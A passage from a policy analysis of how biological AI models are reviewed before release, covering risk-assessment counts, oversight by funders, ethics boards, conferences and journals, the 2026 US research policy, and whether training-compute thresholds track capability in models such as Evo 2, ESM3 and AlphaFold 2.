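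RAND Europe found 1,131 biological tools, judged that 367 of them might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, and chose 57 for detailed study (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received the highest rating for concern.

The two databases cover different periods and do not list the same models, but the RAND figures show how much the choice of denominator matters. The published percentage would be the same whether the twelve risk assessments outside the frontier group covered nearly every model on a list as short as 13 or none of them. The RAND team did not assess the remaining 1,074 tools in its search in the same detail, so they cannot be assumed safe.

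The most useful denominator would be the number of releases that a quick screen had flagged as worth examining. The screen might flag models that were trained on viruses that infect humans or that can design such viruses. The denominator should count decisions to release rather than individual models. Epoch AI told its language model to list different sizes of a model separately, so one assessment, or one failure to make an assessment, can appear several times in its list.

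The database already contains much of the information needed to calculate a separate rate for pathogen-related models. It has a category for models that predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily they spread or how well they resist drugs, and it records that 38 models trained on GISAID, a collection that includes influenza and coronavirus sequences. The proportion of those 38 with a risk assessment would be more informative than the proportion of all 1,196, even though many of the 38 probably help with vaccines or surveillance.

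Epoch AI has removed safeguard information from the public version of the database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. This is a sensible precaution, since the full version could help someone find capable models that lack safeguards. It also means that others cannot calculate the more useful proportion without permission.

### Reviews that do not appear in the paper

The language model looked for safeguards only in papers, so it would have missed any biosecurity work that the papers left out. Developers sometimes describe a review elsewhere, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaFold 3. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of how developers handle biosecurity, drawn from public statements as well as journal articles.

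Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, studied ethics reporting in another field, computer security. They examined all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024, interviewed 24 researchers, and concluded that published ethics sections omit many of the discussions the authors may have had.

Biologists may also leave safety assessments out of their papers, but this probably does not explain most of the gap. A conversation between colleagues would not count as a formal risk assessment, and a team that had consulted outside experts would have some reason to mention it. Even if only one in five assessments were reported, the true number outside the frontier group would be about 60 out of 1,174, or 5 per cent.

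Epoch AI may also have missed restricted access. The instructions it published for its language model list four kinds of safeguard, but not managed access, so a laboratory that checked who was requesting its weights might have been placed in the "none described" group. The effect is probably small, since few developers restrict access to their models.

The search also missed some models. The researchers could not download 643 papers automatically. They obtained 478 of these by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually. They also know little about models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. Those companies may review their models more or less carefully than universities do, but a model kept inside a company poses a different problem from one that anybody can download.

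Asking developers directly would help show whether a review was never done or just never described. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did this for 30 widely used general-purpose agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. They recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so a survey of university laboratories might also leave many questions unanswered.

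Safeguards are also a poor measure of how often models are reviewed. Epoch AI did not test how well any of the safeguards work. A developer who carefully assesses a harmless model has no reason to add one, so the 1.4 per cent figure does not capture such assessments.

### Similar counts outside biology

No equivalent count seems to exist for game-playing agents or systems that identify where a photograph was taken. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest count for AI models in general, analysing 461,181 model cards from the hosting site Hugging Face. About 14 per cent of the cards had a section on risks or limitations, but in most of those the developers had left the standard template unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, or 2.1 per cent, contained substantive information about risk.

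This is close to the figures for biology, but partly by coincidence. Rao and colleagues would count a warning that a model may be biased, which would not qualify as a pre-release risk assessment. Hugging Face also hosts huge numbers of copies and minor variants, whose owners may have had nothing new to report.

Agents have better documentation, though little of it concerns safety. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for four of their 30 systems, all prominent commercial products. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems, including 18 academic projects. Developers had released the code for 16 of those 18, but there was little public information about safety testing across the whole index.

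*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a study of hacking agents, comes closest to solving the denominator problem. It reviewed 54 papers presenting systems that use language models to break into computers without step-by-step human direction. The systems were generally meant to help people test their own defences, but an attacker could use them against someone else. Unlike a typical protein model, every one of them has an obvious harmful use.

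The authors acknowledged that possibility in 57 per cent of the papers, but reported a concrete measure to reduce it in only 15 per cent. Happe and Cito counted restricted access and specific advice for defenders as such measures, so their standard was in some ways easier to meet than a formal risk assessment. In 91 per cent of the papers, the authors described how they kept the experiment itself under control, for example by isolating the agent from other computers. They released the code in 39 per cent of cases, and withheld it or restricted access for security reasons in 7 per cent.

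## What ethics boards, conferences, journals and funders check

A developer that never assesses its own model may still have to satisfy a funder, a university, a conference and a journal, any of which could in principle catch a danger the developer missed. For example, a hypothetical group at an American university wants a federal grant to train a model to design proteins that attach to parts of viruses and might work as antiviral drugs. The group plans to make a few of the proteins in bacteria, post a preprint with the code and weights, present the method at a machine-learning conference and publish the full results in a journal.

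| Stage | Who looks | At what | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funding agency | Scientific merit, benefits, plans to make a pathogen more dangerous | Can refuse or withdraw money |
| Research on people | University ethics board | Risks to participants | Can forbid the study, but has no role if nobody takes part |
| Laboratory work | University biosafety committee | Handling of organisms and DNA | Can hold up experiments, but not the model's release |
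| Preprint and weights | Preprint server's screeners; usually nobody for the weights | Dangerous material in the manuscript | Can decline to post the manuscript |
| Conference | Reviewers, sometimes ethics reviewers | Scientific merit, ethical concerns | Can reject the paper |
| Journal | Editors and reviewers, sometimes a dual-use committee | Scientific merit, dangerous details | Can reject the paper or ask for changes |

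### The grant

The US National Science Foundation judges applications on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts". Applicants could discuss misuse under the second, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that they have little incentive to mention harms, because funders word their criteria mostly in terms of public benefit. The group's application would probably describe the antiviral drugs and leave out what else the model might design.

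Biology has a separate system for dual-use research. In May 2024 the U.S. Government issued a policy requiring universities to identify risky work with pathogens and toxins, weigh its risks and benefits, and plan how to reduce the risks. For work done only on computers, the policy encouraged but did not require universities to oversee projects that could produce a model directly enabling the design of a new toxin or a pathogen with pandemic potential. A university that followed this guidance would have considered whether to do the research at all and how to share the results responsibly, which is close to a pre-release risk assessment.

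At least one biomedical research centre, the Van Andel Institute in Michigan, acted on it. Its internal policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), includes a procedure for identifying purely computational work of this kind.

The federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order was mainly about gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

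The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after the deadline. It bars federal agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. When a project only might have such a result, an independent body reviews it first. Applicants must state in writing whether their work falls under these definitions, and the independent body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

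These powers are much stronger than those of any conference or journal, but they hardly affect the model. Purely computational research is "not prohibited by this policy" unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. The exemption expressly covers developing biological models and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent based on such a design. The hypothetical group could therefore train and publish its model freely, but would need a review before building an altered virus designed with it.

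This makes some sense, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and the funder can still intervene before the grant holder makes it. However, it protects only against the grant holder. Once the weights are public, someone with no federal grant can use them without asking any agency.

The new policy also drops the 2024 guidance on computational work. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The guidance was voluntary, so little has changed legally, but a university that wants to review its own models no longer has a federal text to work from. The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, had wanted Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research and to the private sector.

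Much of the new system is not yet in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy to grant holders on 28 July. The independent review body was due by 18 October and agency guidance by 17 November, but no guidance seems to have appeared by early December. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could complicate the rules.

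Private funders can set any conditions they like. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), describe the Bio Funders Compact, which encourages funders to review biosecurity before awarding money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, launched the compact in 2024 with three other founding signatories. The founding signatories began with traditional biosecurity but have become increasingly concerned with AI models.

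A funder that wants to review safety needs someone who can judge the risk. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy that funds Biohub, told the National Academies workshop that his organisation was new to the subject and had found it hard to get guidance. It eventually brought in outside experts and built a risk framework for all its biological models.

### University boards

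The group would not normally have to consult the university's ethics board. In the United States, these institutional review boards exist to protect people who take part in research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that boards such as Stanford University's do not count studying an algorithm as human-subjects research, so they do not review most AI research.

If the group added an experiment in which volunteers tried to use the model, the board would examine the volunteers' consent, privacy and safety, but not what other people might later do with the model. Under the federal rules at 45 CFR 46.111, a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research."

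*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that ethics boards also try to reduce risks to living people whom a study could harm even though they aren't taking part in it. That might cover a volunteer's family, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the unknown victims of a weapon that someone might one day design with a published model.

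The laboratory work would probably go to a different body, the institutional biosafety committee, because the group would be putting synthetic DNA into bacteria. NIH (2026) proposed new rules for these committees in August and invited comments until 19 October. The draft covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with known or potential biohazards, so a committee would ask whether the bacteria were safe to handle but would not review the model's weights.

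Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford to deal with the harms to society that ethics boards leave out. They made it a condition of funding from one of the university's AI institutes. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant application describing the main risks to society, the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and how they have built those principles into the research design.

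The institute first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science then reads the statements, suggests risks the researchers may have missed and discusses possible changes with them. The institute releases the money after this review. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

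In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large grants and on 29 per cent of the small ones. The most common issues it raised included dual use, harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, all the researchers said they were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project.

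These results are encouraging, but they rest on researchers' own reports, and "influenced" could cover major changes, such as adding a collaborator, or minor ones, such as adding a paragraph. The main advantage for the protein-design group would be timing, because the group could still leave human viruses out of the training data or decide to keep the weights private. But the panel would need a member who could recognise a worrying protein model, and it would have no say over projects funded elsewhere.

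### The preprint and the weights

Perhaps two years later, the group has a working model, sends the manuscript to bioRxiv and uploads the weights to a hosting site. Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv, told the National Academies workshop that the server screens submissions for potentially dangerous material and gives the more worrying ones further review. He added that the server needed more resources and a better way to recognise what to worry about.

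The screeners read the manuscript but do not test the model. A paper about antiviral proteins would probably not concern them, and even if bioRxiv refused it, the weights would stay online. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pointed out that developers can release weights and code at any stage and on almost any platform. Many people who build these tools post their models on their own websites without writing a paper.

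At this point the decision is almost entirely up to the group. OpenAI set an early precedent for caution in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI alone decided when to release each one.

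In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, published advice intended to make such decisions more routine. The partnership urged researchers to consider harmful consequences early in a project, and urged conferences and journals to judge a paper's risks separately from its scientific merit.

Protein designers drew up their own commitments in March 2024, and more than 90 scientists initially signed them. The commitments include avoiding research likely to cause overall harm, helping to evaluate the risks of AI systems, and buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The DNA commitment is probably the most useful, because it is easy to check and applies regardless of what a model can do. But it does not bind non-signatories who download a signatory's model.

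The commitments are voluntary and do not seem to have made documented assessments common. Epoch AI's figure of about 1 per cent covers models released since September 2024, six months after the scientists published the commitments. Most developers in that count had probably never signed, so the figure is weak evidence of whether signatories keep their promises.

### Conferences

The group next submits its method to a machine-learning conference. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring every paper to include a "broader impact" statement on positive and negative outcomes. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited and notes that authors were unsure how their statements would be assessed.

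That study analysed 300 of the statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which later collected all 1,898, reports that the themes in the sample included privacy, labour and the environment, but also efficiency and robustness, which are closer to technical qualities than to effects on society. Under the requirement, authors had to write about consequences but did not have to test anything.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, issued ethics guidelines, and had specialist ethics reviewers examine papers that other reviewers had flagged. It received more than 9,000 submissions that year. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) report in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that the conference accepted several subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

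In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had described safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "not applicable", and answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. ICML, another large conference, required an impact statement in 2025 but offered a stock sentence for authors with nothing particular to report. NeurIPS still had its checklist in 2026, and reviewers at both conferences could object to how authors released a model or anticipated misuse. But a protein-design group could complete either form quickly and honestly without ever having thought about misuse.

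The best evidence on what happens after a reviewer objects comes from a third conference, ICLR, which publishes reviews even of rejected papers. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found that at least one reviewer had flagged 2,498 of them, about 5 per cent, for ethics review. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Authors withdrew or ICLR rejected 1,857 of the flagged papers, though not necessarily because of ethics, since ICLR rejects most papers.

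Nishi and colleagues then searched for later public versions of those 1,857 papers and confirmed 446. They compared each with the original to see whether the authors had changed the part of the research the reviewer had objected to.

| Change related to the ethics concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
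| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% |

In the 76 papers with real changes, authors had changed the research, for example by adding safety evaluations, removing personal identifiers or releasing their data differently. In the other 370, or 83 per cent, the research itself did not change. The researchers also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

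The 83 per cent figure probably makes ethics review look somewhat weaker than it is. Nishi and colleagues could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and some reviewers' concerns need only a clearer explanation. Most flags also have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Of the 25 cases Nishi and colleagues read, chosen for variety, nine concerned fairness and discrimination and only four concerned harmful applications.

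In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical issue. A protein-design paper would need a reviewer who happened to know about pathogens, and the next conference would probably assign different reviewers. Nishi and colleagues therefore suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit. They also propose an early ethics submission, before authors finish their experiments. Both changes might help with a paper, but if a model's weights are public by the time the paper is resubmitted, only the early submission could have affected their release.

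### Journals

Biology journals have more experience with dangerous papers. In 2011 two research groups submitted studies of laboratory-modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended withholding the details, but a World Health Organization panel supported publishing the studies in full, and the journals did.

The American Society for Microbiology created a committee to examine papers with dual-use concerns. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. It is hard to tell whether dangerous papers are rare or the bar for rejection is high without knowing how many papers the committee has examined.

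The US policy of July 2026 leaves journals to decide for themselves. Under it, editors "could consider" stricter review for papers on research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Most papers about computer models would not fit that description.

Imperiale thought the publication stage was "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work, and noted that authors who face restrictions at one journal can try others until one accepts. For the hypothetical group, journal review comes even later, after the weights have gone online with the preprint.

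A journal can do more when researchers have withheld material. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The full data and code might have helped someone evade the screening.

The researchers posted the first public version as a preprint in December 2024, only after a long review of the risks. One of them, James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, described the process at the workshop. Reviewers' opinions varied widely and tended to follow their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have the most influence, since the team might keep removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans concluded that the field needed more formal norms about which information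 is too hazardous to publish.

*Science* published the final paper in October 2025. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive material in place of a public repository. Scientists who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is, and can make items public if the danger passes. Microsoft, which led the research, funded this with an endowment.

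This managed access let other scientists check a sensitive result without making the material public. The researchers could arrange it because they had considered misuse before they posted anything. A standing committee and an endowment would be excessive for most protein models.

### The open-science objection

Many computational biologists are wary of stricter checks. Open models let other scientists verify results and build on them, and many participants at the National Academies workshop noted that openness also speeds up work on countermeasures against disease. Gitter wanted openness to be the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Restrictions can also be unfair to scientists with fewer resources, and Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking those scientists to help design any rules on access.

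Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, worry that a focus on dual use can sideline policies to secure the benefits, such as public funding for new antibiotics, and that making developers responsible for reducing risks can burden innovation. They accept the need for some safeguards, and would like governments to define standard tests and provide central assessments of what biological models can do. This would suit the hypothetical group, which could send its model to people who knew what to look for.

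Reviewers can also be wrong, and it may be impossible to find out. As Diggans pointed out, nobody can make a suspicious protein just to see whether it would be a good weapon. EvolutionaryScale had less trouble with disagreement than Diggans's team did. Nick Sofroniew said the company's outside experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. Such clear instructions probably make reviews more consistent, but they could also lead reviewers to overlook a new kind of danger.

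Supporters of stronger review reply that nobody can undo an open release, but a developer who starts cautiously can share more later. Imperiale argued that the case for complete openness was stronger when dangerous biology was expensive and few people could do it. He also said that scientists already accept controlled access to data about human subjects. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was doubtful about sharing in stages because he thought people either have access to a design tool or do not.

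Few people at the workshop wanted to examine every project closely. Several favoured starting with a few quick questions, such as whether a model could make a pathogen more virulent. Most projects would pass in minutes, and only those with a yes answer would get a closer look.

The open-science objection applies much more strongly to restricting access than to assessing a model before release. Biohub and the Arc Institute assessed their models and then published the weights, so the assessments took little or nothing away from other scientists. The Arc Institute's decision to leave some viruses out of Evo 2 disadvantaged virologists, but that was a choice about safeguards. The hypothetical group could work with a biosecurity expert for a week and still release everything.

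It is less clear who should make sure this happens. Sever wanted funders and researchers to discuss risks at the start of a project, but Patangay thought funders knew too little about the models compared with the people building them. Imperiale agreed that researchers are the experts on their own work, but said they often do not recognise its dangers. He himself had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined the government's biosecurity advisory board.

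## Training compute and capability in narrow domains

Ethics boards, funders and journals can act only on dangers that somebody recognises. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer only has to count the operations used in training and compare the total with the threshold. For narrow systems, this works only if the models trained with the most compute are also roughly the ones with the most worrying abilities.

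### Estimating the compute of Evo 2

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, was derived for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

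The larger version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives the same figure. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵, is about 4 times as high, and the revoked US order's threshold for models of any kind, 10²⁶, is 44 times as high. The figure is well above the order's separate threshold of 10²³ for biological models.

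The formula is approximate for Evo 2, a hybrid that replaces many of a transformer's usual layers with cheaper ones. This matters little for the large version but could matter for the smaller one, which was trained on 2.4 trillion letters. Its developers call it the 7-billion-parameter version, and the formula gives 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP for that size, just over the biological threshold. Its actual size is 6.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold.

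### The disputed figure for ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues cite the ESM3 preprint for their figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The preprint, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), gives this figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The figure looked far too high for the smallest version. EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, also lists 10²⁴ FLOP alongside the 98-billion-parameter model on its website.

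The supplement to the published paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025), has a separate compute figure for each size. It also explains why the formula seemed to give too little for the largest model. The often-quoted 771 billion tokens are *unique* tokens, and the largest model read many of them more than once, for a total of about 1.8 trillion:

6 × 98.5 billion × 1.8 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

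The open version was trained for 200,000 steps on about 320 billion tokens, less than half of the 771 billion unique tokens. Hayes gives 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for a run of that size, and the formula gives the same figure. An estimate of 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which assumes the open version was trained on all 771 billion tokens, is therefore more than double the correct figure.

The open version of ESM3 crosses none of the thresholds. Its training compute is 37 times lower than 10²³ FLOP and about 3,700 times lower than 10²⁵ FLOP. It is also below the 10²² FLOP threshold in the Commission's draft guidelines. The largest version crosses 10²³ FLOP but not 10²⁵. Qureshi and colleagues' main legal conclusion, that the EU Act probably does not cover ESM3, still holds after the correction.

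### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

AlphaFold 2 made the best-known jump in capability in computational biology with less compute than most of these thresholds. It competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

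The usual formula doesn't suit AlphaFold 2, because the model compares pairs of amino acids and passes each protein through the same network several times, so its hardware gives a better estimate of training compute. Google DeepMind trained it on 128 TPU v3 cores for about eleven days. At each core's full rated speed of roughly 60 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but real training runs are slower. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says that Evo 2 used about 150 times more compute than "AlphaFold", without naming the version. That would put AlphaFold at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Both estimates are far below 10²³ FLOP.

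ESM3's developers later tested their models on the CASP14 proteins using LDDT, which measures how well the predicted distances between atoms match the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. AlphaFold 2 scored 0.857, and the largest ESM3, with at least 140 times the training compute, scored 0.724. The comparison is a little unfair to ESM3, which had no special training for this task and was given only the protein's own sequence, while AlphaFold 2 also looks up related proteins. But the reason for AlphaFold 2's higher score would not matter to an evaluator interested in what a tool can do.

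The table compares these models with the poker program Pluribus. Pluribus's 12,400 core hours amount to less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, even if each core did 100 billion operations a second. The thresholds considered are 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the comparison with them is based on compute alone.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability reached | Thresholds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Under 10¹⁹ | Beat professionals at six-player poker | All three |
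| ESM3, open version | 2.7 × 10²¹ | Slightly better than a model twice its size at predicting which parts of a protein touch | All three |
| AlphaFold 2 | At most about 7.5 × 10²¹ | Far ahead of every rival at CASP14 | All three |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 9.4 × 10²² | Recognised where genes start in 36 species | All three, the lowest only narrowly |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Solved 66 per cent of a set of hard design tasks after fine-tuning | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
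| Evo 2, larger version | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Wrote DNA as long as a small bacterial genome, with nearly 70 per cent of its genes resembling known families | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |

These capabilities are too different to rank, which makes it hard to represent them all with a single number.

### Data that compute cannot replace

Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological models more than compute does, and that compute may be an even poorer guide to abilities related to misuse.

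Far more protein sequences are known than have been studied in detail. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. The Protein Data Bank had only about 213,000 experimentally determined structures, and it was growing by 6.5 per cent a year. More computing power can't produce more experimental data. AlphaFold 2 did so well partly because its designers found an efficient way to learn from the existing structures.

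ESM3's developers trained two versions of the model with the same compute but different data. They filtered 10.6 million sequences of concern from the open version's training data and applied no such filter to the other's. The two models performed about equally on most non-viral tests. On viral proteins, the filtered model was slightly worse at predicting structures (0.56 against 0.60) and substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations. A compute threshold would treat the two models identically, although the unfiltered one is clearly more relevant to biosecurity.

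Evo 2 used about 800 times as much compute as the open ESM3, and a regulator who looked only at compute would examine it before any other biological model in the table. But its training data also excluded human viruses, and Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between its scores and laboratory measurements on proteins from those viruses.

### Self-play and search

Game-playing programs can avoid the shortage of data. The rules of poker and chess are exact, so a program can play against itself as often as its developers like and learn from the results. Each game provides new, correctly labelled training data. A small program can become superhuman this way because it only needs to learn the game.

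Such programs, including Pluribus, also search through possible moves while playing. This search can make them much stronger, but the compute it uses does not count as training compute.

Biology has no perfect simulator, but imperfect ones can sometimes do a similar job. The Evo 2 team used two such models, Enformer and Borzoi, to design DNA that would be open or tightly packed at chosen places. Evo 2 generated many short pieces, Enformer and Borzoi predicted how a cell would pack them, and the search extended the best ones. Results improved steadily as the team used more compute for the search. With at least 30 candidates at each step, the predictions separated open from tightly packed regions with a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version in *Nature*, reports that laboratory experiments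 have since validated some of the patterns.

The two predictors were imperfect. When the researchers replaced Evo 2's proposals with random DNA, the search still found sequences that scored well, but the two predictors' scores for them differed more. Brixi and colleagues suspect that some of these sequences scored well because of errors in the predictors. Poker doesn't have this problem because the rules determine who won. Self-play is therefore a strong reason to distrust compute thresholds for game agents, but a weaker one for biological models until simulators improve.

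### Fine-tuning and cheaper repeats

Many developers fine-tune models that others trained, so they don't pay for most of the training. Among the 253 fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's database, ESM-2 is the most common starting point, followed by ProtBERT with 15 models, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 with 7 each.

Fine-tuning takes little compute. Fine-tuning the open ESM3 on 100,000 proteins, each 300 amino acids long, would take 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 30 million amino acids ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. If a rule also counted the original training, the total would be barely higher than the original training compute and still far below 10²³ FLOP.

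Fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's capability. ESM3's developers tested it on design tasks in which a new protein must hold a few amino acids in exactly the right positions to bind a small molecule. Given 128 attempts at each task, the largest ESM3 model, with 98 billion parameters, solved 27 per cent of the tasks before fine-tuning and 66 per cent after fine-tuning on examples of good and bad designs. RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, solved 48 per cent, which was better than the original model but worse than the fine-tuned one.

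The compute needed to match an old result also falls. An early run of the smallest ESM3 used 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and matched a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 at predicting which amino acids touch, with about 27 times less compute. This comparison overstates the saving somewhat, because ESM3 learned partly from structures that AlphaFold and another model had predicted, and its total does not include the compute used to produce those structures.

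Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech trained a model in a day that predicted the effects of mutations about as well as an ESM model that had taken over 15,000 times as many GPU hours. The Arc Institute has also released a 20-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 that it says performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter version at twice the speed. A compute threshold set just below today's best model may therefore miss an equally good one a year or two later.

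Larger models still perform better in some domains. *ProtLingo* (2026) presents a protein model that uses only part of its network at a time. Of the models compared, it had the best accuracy for its size, but the larger conventional models generally scored highest.

### Whether larger protein models predict mutations better

If compute is a good guide to capability in biology, larger protein models should be better at predicting which mutations help or harm a protein. This ability is useful for designing drugs and enzymes, and it would also matter for misuse. Researchers usually test it with ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 experiments in which laboratories made many altered versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The model, which has not been trained on these measurements, scores how plausible each sequence is and ranks the versions by score. The correlation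 between its ranking and the laboratory's is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated.

Early results were mixed. *RITA* (2022) found that accuracy rose with size in a family of models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. *ProGen2* (2022) reported that accuracy peaked at 764 million parameters and fell in larger models. The two findings may be compatible, since *RITA* did not test models much larger than the size at which *ProGen2* peaked.

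Later work mostly supports a peak. The blog post *protein lms* (2026) summarises an analysis by Pascal Notin, who found that performance in several families of models levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion. Fairly simple methods that combine a protein's structure with an alignment of related sequences outperformed models with billions of parameters, and Evo 2 ranked near the bottom. Its low overall rank is compatible with Brixi and colleagues' earlier description of Evo 2 as competitive with the best protein models of one particular type.

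Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, also found that predictions get worse beyond a certain model size. A protein language model learns how likely a sequence is to appear in its training data, and researchers use that likelihood to estimate how well the protein works. Hou and colleagues showed that the model's size, its training data and chance can all make this likelihood diverge from how well the protein works. Databases contain the proteins that evolution happened to produce and scientists happened to sequence. A larger model can get better at predicting those proteins while getting worse at judging which proteins work.

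More data seems to help more reliably than more parameters. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared 14 models trained the same way on successive yearly releases of a protein database, from 2011 to 2024. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data*, apparently its conference abstract, reports that performance was still improving as the database grew, although some years brought no gain.

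Specialised models can also outperform more general ones on particular genes. *Beyond the Black Box* tested several predictors on 39 variants of a gene linked to a blood-vessel disorder. AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model adapted from AlphaFold, scored 0.935 at separating harmful variants from benign ones, while the smaller Evo 2 model scored 0.708. Only 11 of the variants were benign, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

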